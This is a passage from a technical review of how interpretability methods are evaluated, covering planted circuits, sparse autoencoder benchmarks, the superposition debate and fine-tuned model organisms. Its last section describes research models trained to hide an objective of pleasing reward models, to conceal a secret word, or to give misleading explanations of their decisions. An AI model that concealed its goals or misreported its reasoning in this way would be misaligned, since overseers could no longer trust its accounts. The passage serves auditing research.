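With 16 answer keys, Gupta and colleagues could compare discovery methods statistically. They varied how many connections each method kept and computed the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), as Conmy and colleagues had done for compiled networks. An AUROC can be read as the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. ACDC came out ahead, although not clearly ahead of everything:

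| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC has the higher AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork Probing, choosing components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork Probing, choosing connections | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.099 | 0.56 |

Earlier comparisons on a handful of circuits had not separated ACDC from Subnetwork Probing, so the first row is progress. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, however. The original form of Subnetwork Probing chooses components, and Gupta and colleagues counted every connection between two retained components as found, including wrong ones. The version that chooses connections directly nearly closes the gap. Its p-value is below 0.05, but its effect of 0.54 is close to the 0.5 expected from a coin toss, and testing ten pairs of methods would occasionally produce a p-value of that size by chance.

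Gupta and colleagues also conclude from a non-significant difference that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC. Sixteen networks are too few to support that conclusion, although the small effect size suggests that the two methods are close.

More seriously, the ranking may depend on how the circuits were planted. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the planted networks, possibly because they had trained them to 100% on both kinds of swap. Unlike ACDC, EAP and Subnetwork Probing rely on gradients, so their poor results might come mostly from this strict training and be a weak guide to how they would do on a network trained to predict text. EAP-IG also uses gradients, but it averages them along a path between two inputs, which would help if the gradient is tiny only near the ends of the path.

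A known circuit also shows what kinds of mistakes a method makes, which a faithfulness score doesn't. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counted errors on 16 InterpBench networks for EAP, EAP-IG and a new method, CircuitLasso. Missed connections made up 72% to 81% of the errors, so all three methods tended to leave out real connections rather than add false ones. Because the networks follow written programs, the known circuit can specify what each component does as well as where it is. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench to test explanations of components, arguing that earlier benchmarks tested only whether a method could locate them.

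### Two scores that can disagree

The circuit track of *MIB*, whose causal-variable track featured in the comparison of DAS with other methods, uses both kinds of evidence. For ordinary language models it relies on faithfulness. A discovery method usually gives every connection a score, so a researcher can extract a circuit of any size by keeping the highest-scoring ones. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the connections, and $f(C_k)$ is its faithfulness score, *MIB* combines the scores for all sizes in two ways:

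$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk.$$

The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is higher when circuits perform the task well, and the *circuit–model difference* (CMD) is lower when they behave like the full model. Methods can rank differently on the two scores. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size, while another's have 1.4 at half the sizes and 0.8 at the rest. The second method has a better CPR (1.1 against 0.9) but a worse CMD (0.3 against 0.1). Its circuits outperform the model at half the sizes, which doesn't make them better explanations of the model, so CMD is the more relevant score here.

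Researchers have since improved on both. Arad and colleagues report that three teams submitted eight methods to this track of the 2025 competition, and that the teams made gains by combining and regularising methods. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes the entry that ranked first on both CPR and CMD, which merges several variants of EAP with a method that learns which connections to remove.

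*MIB* also includes a network trained to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task, and can score methods against that circuit by AUROC. A method that does well on one kind of score could do badly on the other. Exact edge patching, the slow procedure that EAP approximates with gradients, replaces the activation on one connection at a time and measures how much the output changes.

As a made-up example, suppose the method had a CMD of 0.05 on GPT-2 small, where 0 is perfect, and an AUROC of 0.3 on the planted network, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking averages 0.5. It would usually rank a connection outside the known circuit above one inside it, and reversing its ranking would raise the AUROC to 0.7.

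Two such numbers wouldn't strictly contradict each other, because they would come from different networks. Exact edge patching might work well on GPT-2 but fail on the planted network because of something specific to that network. Very small gradients couldn't directly cause this failure, since exact edge patching doesn't use gradients.

The scores also measure different things. A circuit gets a good CMD if it preserves the model's behaviour, whichever of several sufficient pathways it contains. To get a good AUROC, a method has to rank the listed connections highly, including any that look unimportant when replaced one at a time. The planted network could well contain such connections, because if the four heads in a layer share a job, replacing the input to one of them may have little effect.

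The known circuit could also be wrong, because it specifies more detail than the training tested. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of the indirect-object circuit to a whole layer, so their swaps never tested which of the layer's four heads performed the step, or which connections it used. Geng and colleagues had a related problem when they used InterpBench to show that faithfulness scores can misrank circuits. InterpBench's own evaluation keeps or removes whole components. They found that keeping only the connections InterpBench lists could lose part of what those components contribute, so they had to keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit to reproduce the circuit's behaviour.

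Computing both scores on the same planted network would help separate these explanations. If a method had a low AUROC but a CMD near 0, its circuits would preserve the behaviour without matching the key, and researchers could test directly whether the unmatched connections do anything. When the scores come from different networks, a low CMD on GPT-2 is not evidence that a method would find a known circuit, nor is a low AUROC on one small network evidence that it finds the wrong circuit in GPT-2.

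### How independent the answer key is

Designers choose the location of a planted circuit before training starts, so its location doesn't depend on a discovery method. In this respect, planted circuits are a much better answer key than the circuits people found in GPT-2. The swaps replace a component's whole output, so a flexible map cannot create a false match the way one did in Sutter and colleagues' experiments.

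Only the interchange interventions establish that the network uses the chosen components and ignores the others. ACDC and exact edge patching depend on the same operation, and EAP approximates it. If interchange interventions miss something about how the network computes, the methods and the ground truth they are tested against will both miss it, and their agreement won't reveal the error.

One blind spot is already known. The strict loss penalises a component only if the output changes when its activation comes from another input, so it allows any contribution that is the same for every input. Return to $3x + 2$, and suppose that strict training produces

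$$h_1 = 3x, \qquad h_2 = 2, \qquad h_3 = 0.$$

Replacing $h_2$ with its value on another input, or with its average, changes nothing because $h_2$ is always 2. Setting it to zero changes the answer for $x = 1$ from 5 to 3. Whether $h_2$ belongs to the circuit depends on whether the explanation should include the source of the constant. Gupta and colleagues' training excludes $h_2$ from the circuit in advance.

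They also tested their 16 main networks with other ablations. Replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with their averages again had almost no effect on the output. Replacing them with zeros did affect the output for some components in eight of the 16 networks. The worst case was a network that tracks the difference between the fractions of opening and closing tokens, where zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of the outputs. In the spam detector, zeroing the circuit's own components changed no outputs, while zeroing components outside it changed up to 10% of them.

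Gupta and colleagues suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, or that the result may just confirm the common view that zero ablation is unreliable. They lean towards the second explanation for most of the components concerned, whose activations are small and vary little, as one would expect if they contributed a constant. They say they don't yet understand the role of a few others, such as the last MLP in a network that counts words by length.

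The constant-contribution explanation is plausible, but it doesn't cover another result from Gupta and colleagues. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages at once, accuracy fell to between 63% and 100% on the classification tasks and to zero on the fraction of x's. They point out that the fraction task counts an output as wrong if it moves by more than 0.05, and that replacing many components at once can put any network in an unusual state. But the outputs can only range from 0 to 1, and just 29% were within 0.1 of the original and 84% within 0.25. A researcher who found this correct circuit in a language model and scored it this way would probably reject it.

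Later networks seem to match their known circuits more closely, at least under the kind of replacement used to train them. In ten of these networks, Geng and colleagues replaced all activations outside the circuit with activations from other inputs, and the circuits gave the same answers as the full networks 97.3% to 100% of the time. They had selected large circuits that survived conversion to connections, so agreement may be somewhat lower across the whole collection. Strict training also covers only inputs from the task. A component that is constant on those inputs may do something else on others, where the known circuit no longer serves as ground truth.

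InterpBench's more obvious limits are its size and simplicity. Each network does only one task, so it has few features and can represent them with little overlap. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders. They describe the collection as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on these networks will not be faithful on the largest language models. The same exception applies as for compiled networks, since the tiny gradients or the key might have caused the failure.

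### Circuits small enough to check by hand

Another way to make a network easier to explain is to restrict its weights but let training determine the algorithm. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. These networks have no planted circuit, so there is no known circuit to compare an explanation with. The hope is that the circuits are small enough for a person to check every part.

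On 20 simple tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One model needed only 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and nine connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. At the opening mark, its first MLP produces one signal that detects a quotation mark of either kind and a second that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the output.

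Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits. Their general test was still ablation. Setting every node outside the circuit to its average activation preserved performance on the task, and removing the circuit's nodes destroyed it. They acknowledge that ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

The circuit for closing nested lists provides better evidence because its explanation was tested with a prediction about new inputs to an intact model, a test that doesn't depend on any choice of ablation. According to the explanation, the model detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as unnested. The complete model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

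Small circuits can also be misleading. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the main result and then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 in the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she". By removing certain nodes, pruning had produced a circuit for a task the model doesn't do.

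Some nodes also changed their meaning when Drori removed the rest of the network. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. In another experiment, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people named, and Drori pruned it using only sentences where the two people had different genders. On those sentences, a model can do just as well by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Many of the pruned circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%.

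Drori mostly replaced activations with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori suggests that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but these would have needed around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The criticism is of the pruning, not of sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines weights one at a time instead of relying on a pruned circuit, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted, far more than in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the level of the best language models.

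## Synthetic data with known features

The networks in InterpBench have too few features to be a good test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An ordinary language model presumably has far more, but nobody has a list of the true ones to compare an SAE's directions with. Researchers therefore score SAEs by proxies, such as how well an SAE reconstructs the activations, whether a language model can describe what a direction responds to, or whether a single direction can recognise French text. An SAE can score well on a proxy for the wrong reason, as Heap and colleagues found when SAEs trained on transformers with random weights got good description scores.

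Researchers can test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on made-up activations. They choose some features, add them together in different combinations, train an SAE on the results and check whether it finds the original features.

### Activations from 16,384 known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a standard test of this kind with 16,384 features. Each feature is a direction in a space of only 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, where 0 would be a right angle. The program makes each activation in four steps:

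1. Decide which features are active. Each has its own probability, from 0.4 for the most common to 0.0005 for the rarest, and some tend to occur together.
2. Give each active feature a random strength, usually around 4 or 5.
3. Apply a hierarchy. Two-thirds of the features form 128 trees, in the way that "golden retriever" comes under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of a parent's four children can be active at a time.
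4. Add up the directions of the active features, weighted by their strengths.

The result is

$$a = b + \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is a feature's direction, $c_i$ its strength and $b$ a constant. On average only 34 of the strengths are above zero. An SAE's output has exactly the same form, so these data suit SAEs as well as any data could.

Each feature that an SAE learns, called a *latent*, has a direction and a rule for when it is active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score the two separately. For the directions, they pair each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and average over the $n$ pairs:

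$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|,$$

where $w_j$ is the latent's direction. This *mean correlation coefficient* is 1 if every latent points exactly along its feature. For the activity, they use the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present). If a feature is present in 100 activations and the latent is active in 90, of which 80 contain the feature, the precision is 0.89, the recall is 0.80 and

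$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.89 \times 0.80}{0.89 + 0.80} \approx 0.84.$$

No SAE came close to a perfect score. The best design, Matryoshka, trains the first few latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group, and so on. Its average F1 peaked at about 0.88. Linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled examples, but their success shows that the activations contained the information needed to detect those features.

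The known features also showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features behind them. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, gave the best reconstructions but did poorly on both measures of recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better and recovered the features even less well. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, researchers would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction.

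Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that current SAEs are at fault, not the assumption that features are linear. But they gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents, too few for each feature to have its own. An SAE with too few latents can lower its reconstruction error by blending several features into one latent. They acknowledge this and argue that SAEs for language models also have too few latents. That may be true, but nobody knows how many features a language model has.

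### Good reconstruction without the features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* removes the shortage. Its toy data have 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time and no correlations or hierarchy. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both numbers were right. The paper measured reconstruction by the share of variance explained,

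$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation $x$.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With 3,200 directions available in 100 dimensions, an SAE can probably get fairly close to most activations by adding up 20 wrong ones.

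The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them. TopK activates the same number of latents on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. The paper suggests the stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

In a second version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

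*Sanity Checks* also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again did best and Matryoshka came last. Matryoshka had come first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own experiments, which did not include TopK. The two papers used different training settings, and *Sanity Checks* scored each true feature by its closest latent without requiring one-to-one pairs. Either difference could explain the reversal. So even when the true features are known, the ranking of methods can depend on how researchers train and score the SAEs.

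### Partly random SAEs on real models

For real activations, where there is no key, *Sanity Checks* compares trained SAEs with three versions that could learn less:

- A *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change. The SAE learns only when to use them.
- A *frozen encoder* has a random, fixed pattern that activates each latent. The SAE learns the threshold and the direction.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* has directions that can move during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

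The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The probing column shows the accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent. The editing column gives a score on RAVEL, the task of changing one fact about a city without changing the others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
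| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

When a language model described the latents, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

The results suggest that an SAE can get most of the usual score with components that learned little or nothing. The paper's conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. No single baseline matches the trained SAE in every column. Across all the layers and models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, with only three training runs each.

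The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. The paper calculates that a given feature has a chance of less than $10^{-315}$ of lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction. That rules out a latent pointing almost exactly at the feature, but not a partial match. A latent that starts at $u$ may move to

$$w = 0.8u + 0.6v,$$

where $v$ is any direction at right angles to $u$. Its cosine similarity with $v$ is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore have learned a good deal about the features. Better evidence comes from a stricter version with a limit of 0.95, which caps the similarity with $v$ at about 0.31. It still scored 0.637 on probing and 0.681 on editing.

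TopK's success on the toy data did not carry over either. On Gemma, its partly random versions were again competitive with the trained one.

### An audit of the proxies

If the features are known, researchers can also check whether the proxies reward SAEs that find them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, did this for scores in SAEBench. Three need explaining:

- *Sparse probing* picks the $k$ latents that best separate texts with some property from texts without it, and trains a classifier on those alone. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five.
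- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two properties, such as profession and gender. It measures how much of the confusion disappears when one switches off the $N$ latents most associated with gender.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) switches off the $N$ latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession, and measures how much more this damages that classifier than those for other professions.

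Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and tested each one on artificial versions of these tasks, such as deciding whether feature 1,347 was active. The table shows how well each proxy's ranking of the SAEs agreed with their ranking by MCC, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. The columns give results for $k$ = 1, 4 and 16 for probing and $N$ = 10, 100 and 500 for the others.

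| Proxy | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAE to hold | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked MCC fairly well. TPP, at its usual setting of $N$ = 10, did not track MCC at all, and agreed with it better on features the SAEs weren't expected to have learned. SCR looks acceptable at $N$ = 10, but it ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true directions and strengths, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

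Chanin counted a proxy as successful if it tracked either MCC or F1. This standard is lenient because the two measures diverge. Allowing more active latents lowers F1 in most designs but leaves MCC steady or raises it. With 16 latents, sparse probing on single features had a correlation of 0.49 with MCC and −0.22 with F1.

The results also depend on how the synthetic data is generated. When Chanin changed how often features occur or how much their strengths vary, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each correlation was calculated from only five trained SAEs, so some of the spread may be due to chance.

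Two other tests used SAEs for real language models. In the first, Chanin tracked four SAEs through training on Gemma 2 2B. As training went on, TPP with 50 or more latents fell in all four and SCR with $N$ = 10 fell in two, although reconstruction kept improving. The synthetic results make it hard to believe that TPP and SCR fell because the SAEs really were getting worse at isolating concepts.

The second test measured *reseed noise* by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average for sae-probes, 0.5% for language-model descriptions, 3% to 6% for SCR and as much as 39% for TPP. If $s$ is a score's standard deviation, two SAEs that have each been scored once need to differ by about

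$$|\Delta| > t\,s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. Here $t$ is 2.78, the usual multiplier for an estimate from five runs. That comes to 0.008 for sae-probes with five latents and 0.086 for SCR with $N$ = 500.

Even a precise proxy may not test whether an SAE's latents have the right directions. Chanin shuffled the directions in a Gemma SAE so that each latent had another latent's direction. The sparse probing and description scores barely changed, because they depend only on when a latent is active, while the editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A good description is therefore no evidence that a latent's direction is right. Chanin could not check the description and editing scores against known features, because both scores need real language and the synthetic features have no meaning.

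### A key to the generator

The ground truth in these experiments describes a procedure that adds vectors together. No network computed the activations, and no later layer uses them. The features are parts of the data, much like the motifs that researchers planted in graphs, so finding them all would show only that an SAE can separate a sparse sum into its parts.

A network might not compute with the features used to generate its input. If random layers preserve sparse structure in the input, as Heap and colleagues suggested, an SAE could recover every one of those features from an untrained layer.

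Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower bound, since an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. A similar argument holds that a method should work on compiled transformers before anyone trusts it on trained ones. Both arguments have a similar exception. Here, a trained network might arrange its features in a way that makes them easier for an SAE to recover than random directions would. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features, how much correlation or how much overlap would be realistic. They point out that the benchmark reproduces patterns seen in language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs probing well despite poor reconstruction. This is some evidence that their settings are realistic, but quite different generators might produce the same patterns.

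The key also assumes that every feature is a single direction, but some properties may need more than one. The days of the week, for instance, could lie on a circle, and an SAE might split the circle among several latents, none of which represents the whole feature.

### The dispute over superposition

The most contested assumption is that networks use superposition, meaning they represent more features than they have dimensions. The idea became popular partly because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread this evidence. He had helped find the original example in 2019, an image classifier that seemed to spread a car feature over neurons for dogs. He now reports that nothing later in the network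 uses that combination of neurons.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He presents this as a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on what counts as one thing.

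Other work gives the claim more support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 200 neurons are enough for near-perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as sparse as a circuit of SAE features. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output. This paper used the activations just before the MLP's final matrix, where the non-linear function has been applied to each number separately. That change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. But the evidence is an ablation score on simple sentences, and a small circuit can preserve the output without being the mechanism the model uses.

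*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study to Cammarata's essay, used a larger Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. A small share of a model's neurons can therefore still be too many for a person to follow.

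Some apparent mixtures of concepts also disappear when researchers look at what a neuron does instead of what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that responds both to John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and to the Gospel writer John. In both cases it adds the token "John". The paper reports that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

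None of this refutes superposition in general. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats the two ideas as related but distinct. If two neurons represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only as many features as dimensions. Neurons that each respond to only one feature can still have overlapping output directions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, and all 36,864 neurons write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so their output directions can't all be at right angles.

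Whether random overlapping directions are a useful test therefore depends on where the SAE is applied. If neurons are the units of computation, an SAE trained on an MLP's neurons solves a problem that the network doesn't have, so its score on such directions matters little. The residual stream has no neurons, so overlapping directions are still reasonable to test there. Neurons don't provide an answer key either, because researchers know where each neuron is but still have to show that a description of what it does is correct.

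### Board positions and supervised dictionaries

Two approaches try to supply known features for a trained network. One uses models that play board games. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe how Karvonen and colleagues (2024) compared an SAE's latents with facts about the board and simple strategic configurations. A computer can work out from the moves whether, for example, a knight is on f3, so these labels are exact, cover every position and don't depend on the SAE.

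But the key describes the game, and Makelov and colleagues object that concepts which make sense to people may not match the model's computation. A model could track "my pieces" and "your pieces" where the key lists white and black ones, or record which squares are under attack without storing each piece separately. An SAE that described such a model correctly would score poorly against the key, just as a radiologist would mark down a map that correctly showed a model relying on the metal letter in an X-ray.

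Makelov and colleagues, who had earlier found the dormant direction in GPT-2, build their comparison from the network's own activations. They use the indirect-object task and describe each sentence by three attributes: the name that should complete it, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. To get a feature for "the answer is Mary", they average a component's activation over all sentences where that is true and subtract the average over all sentences:

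$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

They then rebuild each activation as the overall average plus one feature for each attribute. If a component's activations contain no linear information about an attribute, that attribute's features shrink to zero as the number of sentences grows, a safeguard that a key made of board positions lacks.

Next they check whether the model can use the rebuilt activations. They replace the real activations with the rebuilt ones in groups of attention heads and measure how much of the logit difference survives. They also remove the rebuilt part, leaving only what it failed to capture, which should spoil the answer. To test control, they subtract one name's feature, add another's, and see whether the model changes its answer accordingly.

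An SAE goes through the same tests, and its results are compared with those of the supervised features. It doesn't have to learn the same directions, so it isn't penalised for dividing up the information differently. Some SAEs trained on sentences from the task could edit the attributes about as well as the supervised features could.

The standard is only as reliable as the three attributes it uses, which came from Wang and colleagues' study of the circuit. Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes crucial and found that some sets don't work. The tests would detect a set that omitted something the model needs, but they rely on replacing activations, as the original circuit study did. The tests also require a new analysis for each task, and most of what a language model does has no comparable study to start from.

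## Models fine-tuned to have a known behaviour

Makelov and colleagues had to rely on an earlier circuit study because nobody had chosen what GPT-2 would compute. Researchers can also choose a behaviour themselves and *fine-tune* an ordinary language model (train it a little further) until it follows a particular rule or pursues a particular aim. They call the result a *model organism*. They then give an interpretability tool to an investigator who doesn't know the planted behaviour and see whether the tool helps to find it. The description they check the findings against can be a single sentence, such as "it favours Russia's interests in policy discussions", and the model can be far larger than the networks in InterpBench.

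The design comes from Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to please *reward models*, which stand in for human raters during training, and to conceal that aim. Three of four teams of human investigators worked out the hidden aim, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. The teams used SAEs along with other techniques, so the result doesn't show how much any one technique contributed. People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so later studies have used language models as investigators.

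### What the model gives away

A planted behaviour may be easy to discover just by talking to the model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The models rarely revealed the word, even under adversarial prompting, but a second language model could often guess it from the hints. Tools that read the activations also had some success, but that alone doesn't show that reading the activations was necessary.

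Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the *elicitation confounder*. An apparent gain from an interpretability tool may only mean that the investigator it was compared with hadn't asked the right questions. They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Suppose an investigator has a transcript $D$ of the model's past decisions, an explanation $V$ from the model and a tool's output $W$, and has to predict the decision $Y$ on a new input $X$. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, then

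$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

Here $I$ is the information about the decision, in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), that the tool adds to everything else the investigator has. A tool that adds 0.005 nats can raise the best possible accuracy by at most five percentage points. If the model has already stated its whole rule truthfully, the tool can add no information.

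The limit applies only to a perfect predictor. A real investigator might miss a pattern in the transcript and do better with a tool that only points it out, so better performance does not prove that the tool supplied information beyond the transcript.

### Hidden decision rules

Pando consists of 720 models that control for the confounder. Each makes yes-or-no decisions about inputs with ten fields, five numeric and five binary. The scenarios are buying a car, choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy.

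For each model, Zhong and colleagues drew a random decision tree of depth one to four. A tree of depth three tests three of the ten fields and ignores the other seven. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 100,000 examples and kept only the models that followed their tree on more than 95% of new inputs.

A third of the models learned only to answer. Another third also learned to give a faithful explanation, such as "yes, because oversight is low and risk is above 70". The rest learned to give a misleading explanation based on a second tree that shares no fields with the real one.

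The investigator saw ten random inputs with the model's decisions, plus at most one kind of extra information. GPT-5.1 then wrote a rule, and GPT-4.1 used it to predict the decisions on 90 other inputs. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over all depths.

| Extra information | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
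| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Plain gradients and relevance patching both estimate how strongly each field affects the model's preference for "yes" over "no", but relevance patching modifies the gradient calculation. The *logit lens* converts activations from the middle of the network directly into scores for possible next tokens. *Circuit tracing* draws a graph of the features that lead to the output.

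Asking the models was the most effective method when they had learned to explain themselves faithfully. When their explanations were absent or misleading, the gradient methods raised accuracy by about three to five points, while the logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way and partly overlap, but the comparisons are more precise than the overlap suggests because every tool was tested on the same models and the same ten examples.

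Relevance patching had a larger advantage in naming the fields in the rule. Without explanations, its average F1 score for this was 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the examples alone. The investigator still had to guess the thresholds, which are hard to infer from ten examples.

The investigator never had both a tool and an explanation in these comparisons. The middle column therefore shows that asking the model worked better than relevance patching, but not whether relevance patching would help an investigator who already had a faithful explanation.

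Some of the gain may also have come from information already in the ten examples. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that sampled decision trees consistent with the examples and took a vote among them, without using the model's internals. It scored 77.1% when there were no explanations and 78.5% when the explanations were misleading, and the second score was almost as good as relevance patching's. The language models had therefore not used all the information in the transcript. However, the program had the advantage of being built for rules that are trees, and relevance patching still identified the right fields more accurately, so the gradients probably did supply information that the examples lacked.

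The restriction to ten random examples also favours the tools. With only three examples, relevance patching led by about ten points, and the gaps between methods narrowed with more examples. A real auditor could change one field at a time and see which changes affected the decision, without access to the model's internals.

### Information about the task or the decision

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed the importance scores the tools gave to the five binary fields in 80 car-buying models. Whether a field was in the model's rule explained 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, 19% from plain gradients and 2% from the logit lens. Almost half the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which field was being scored.

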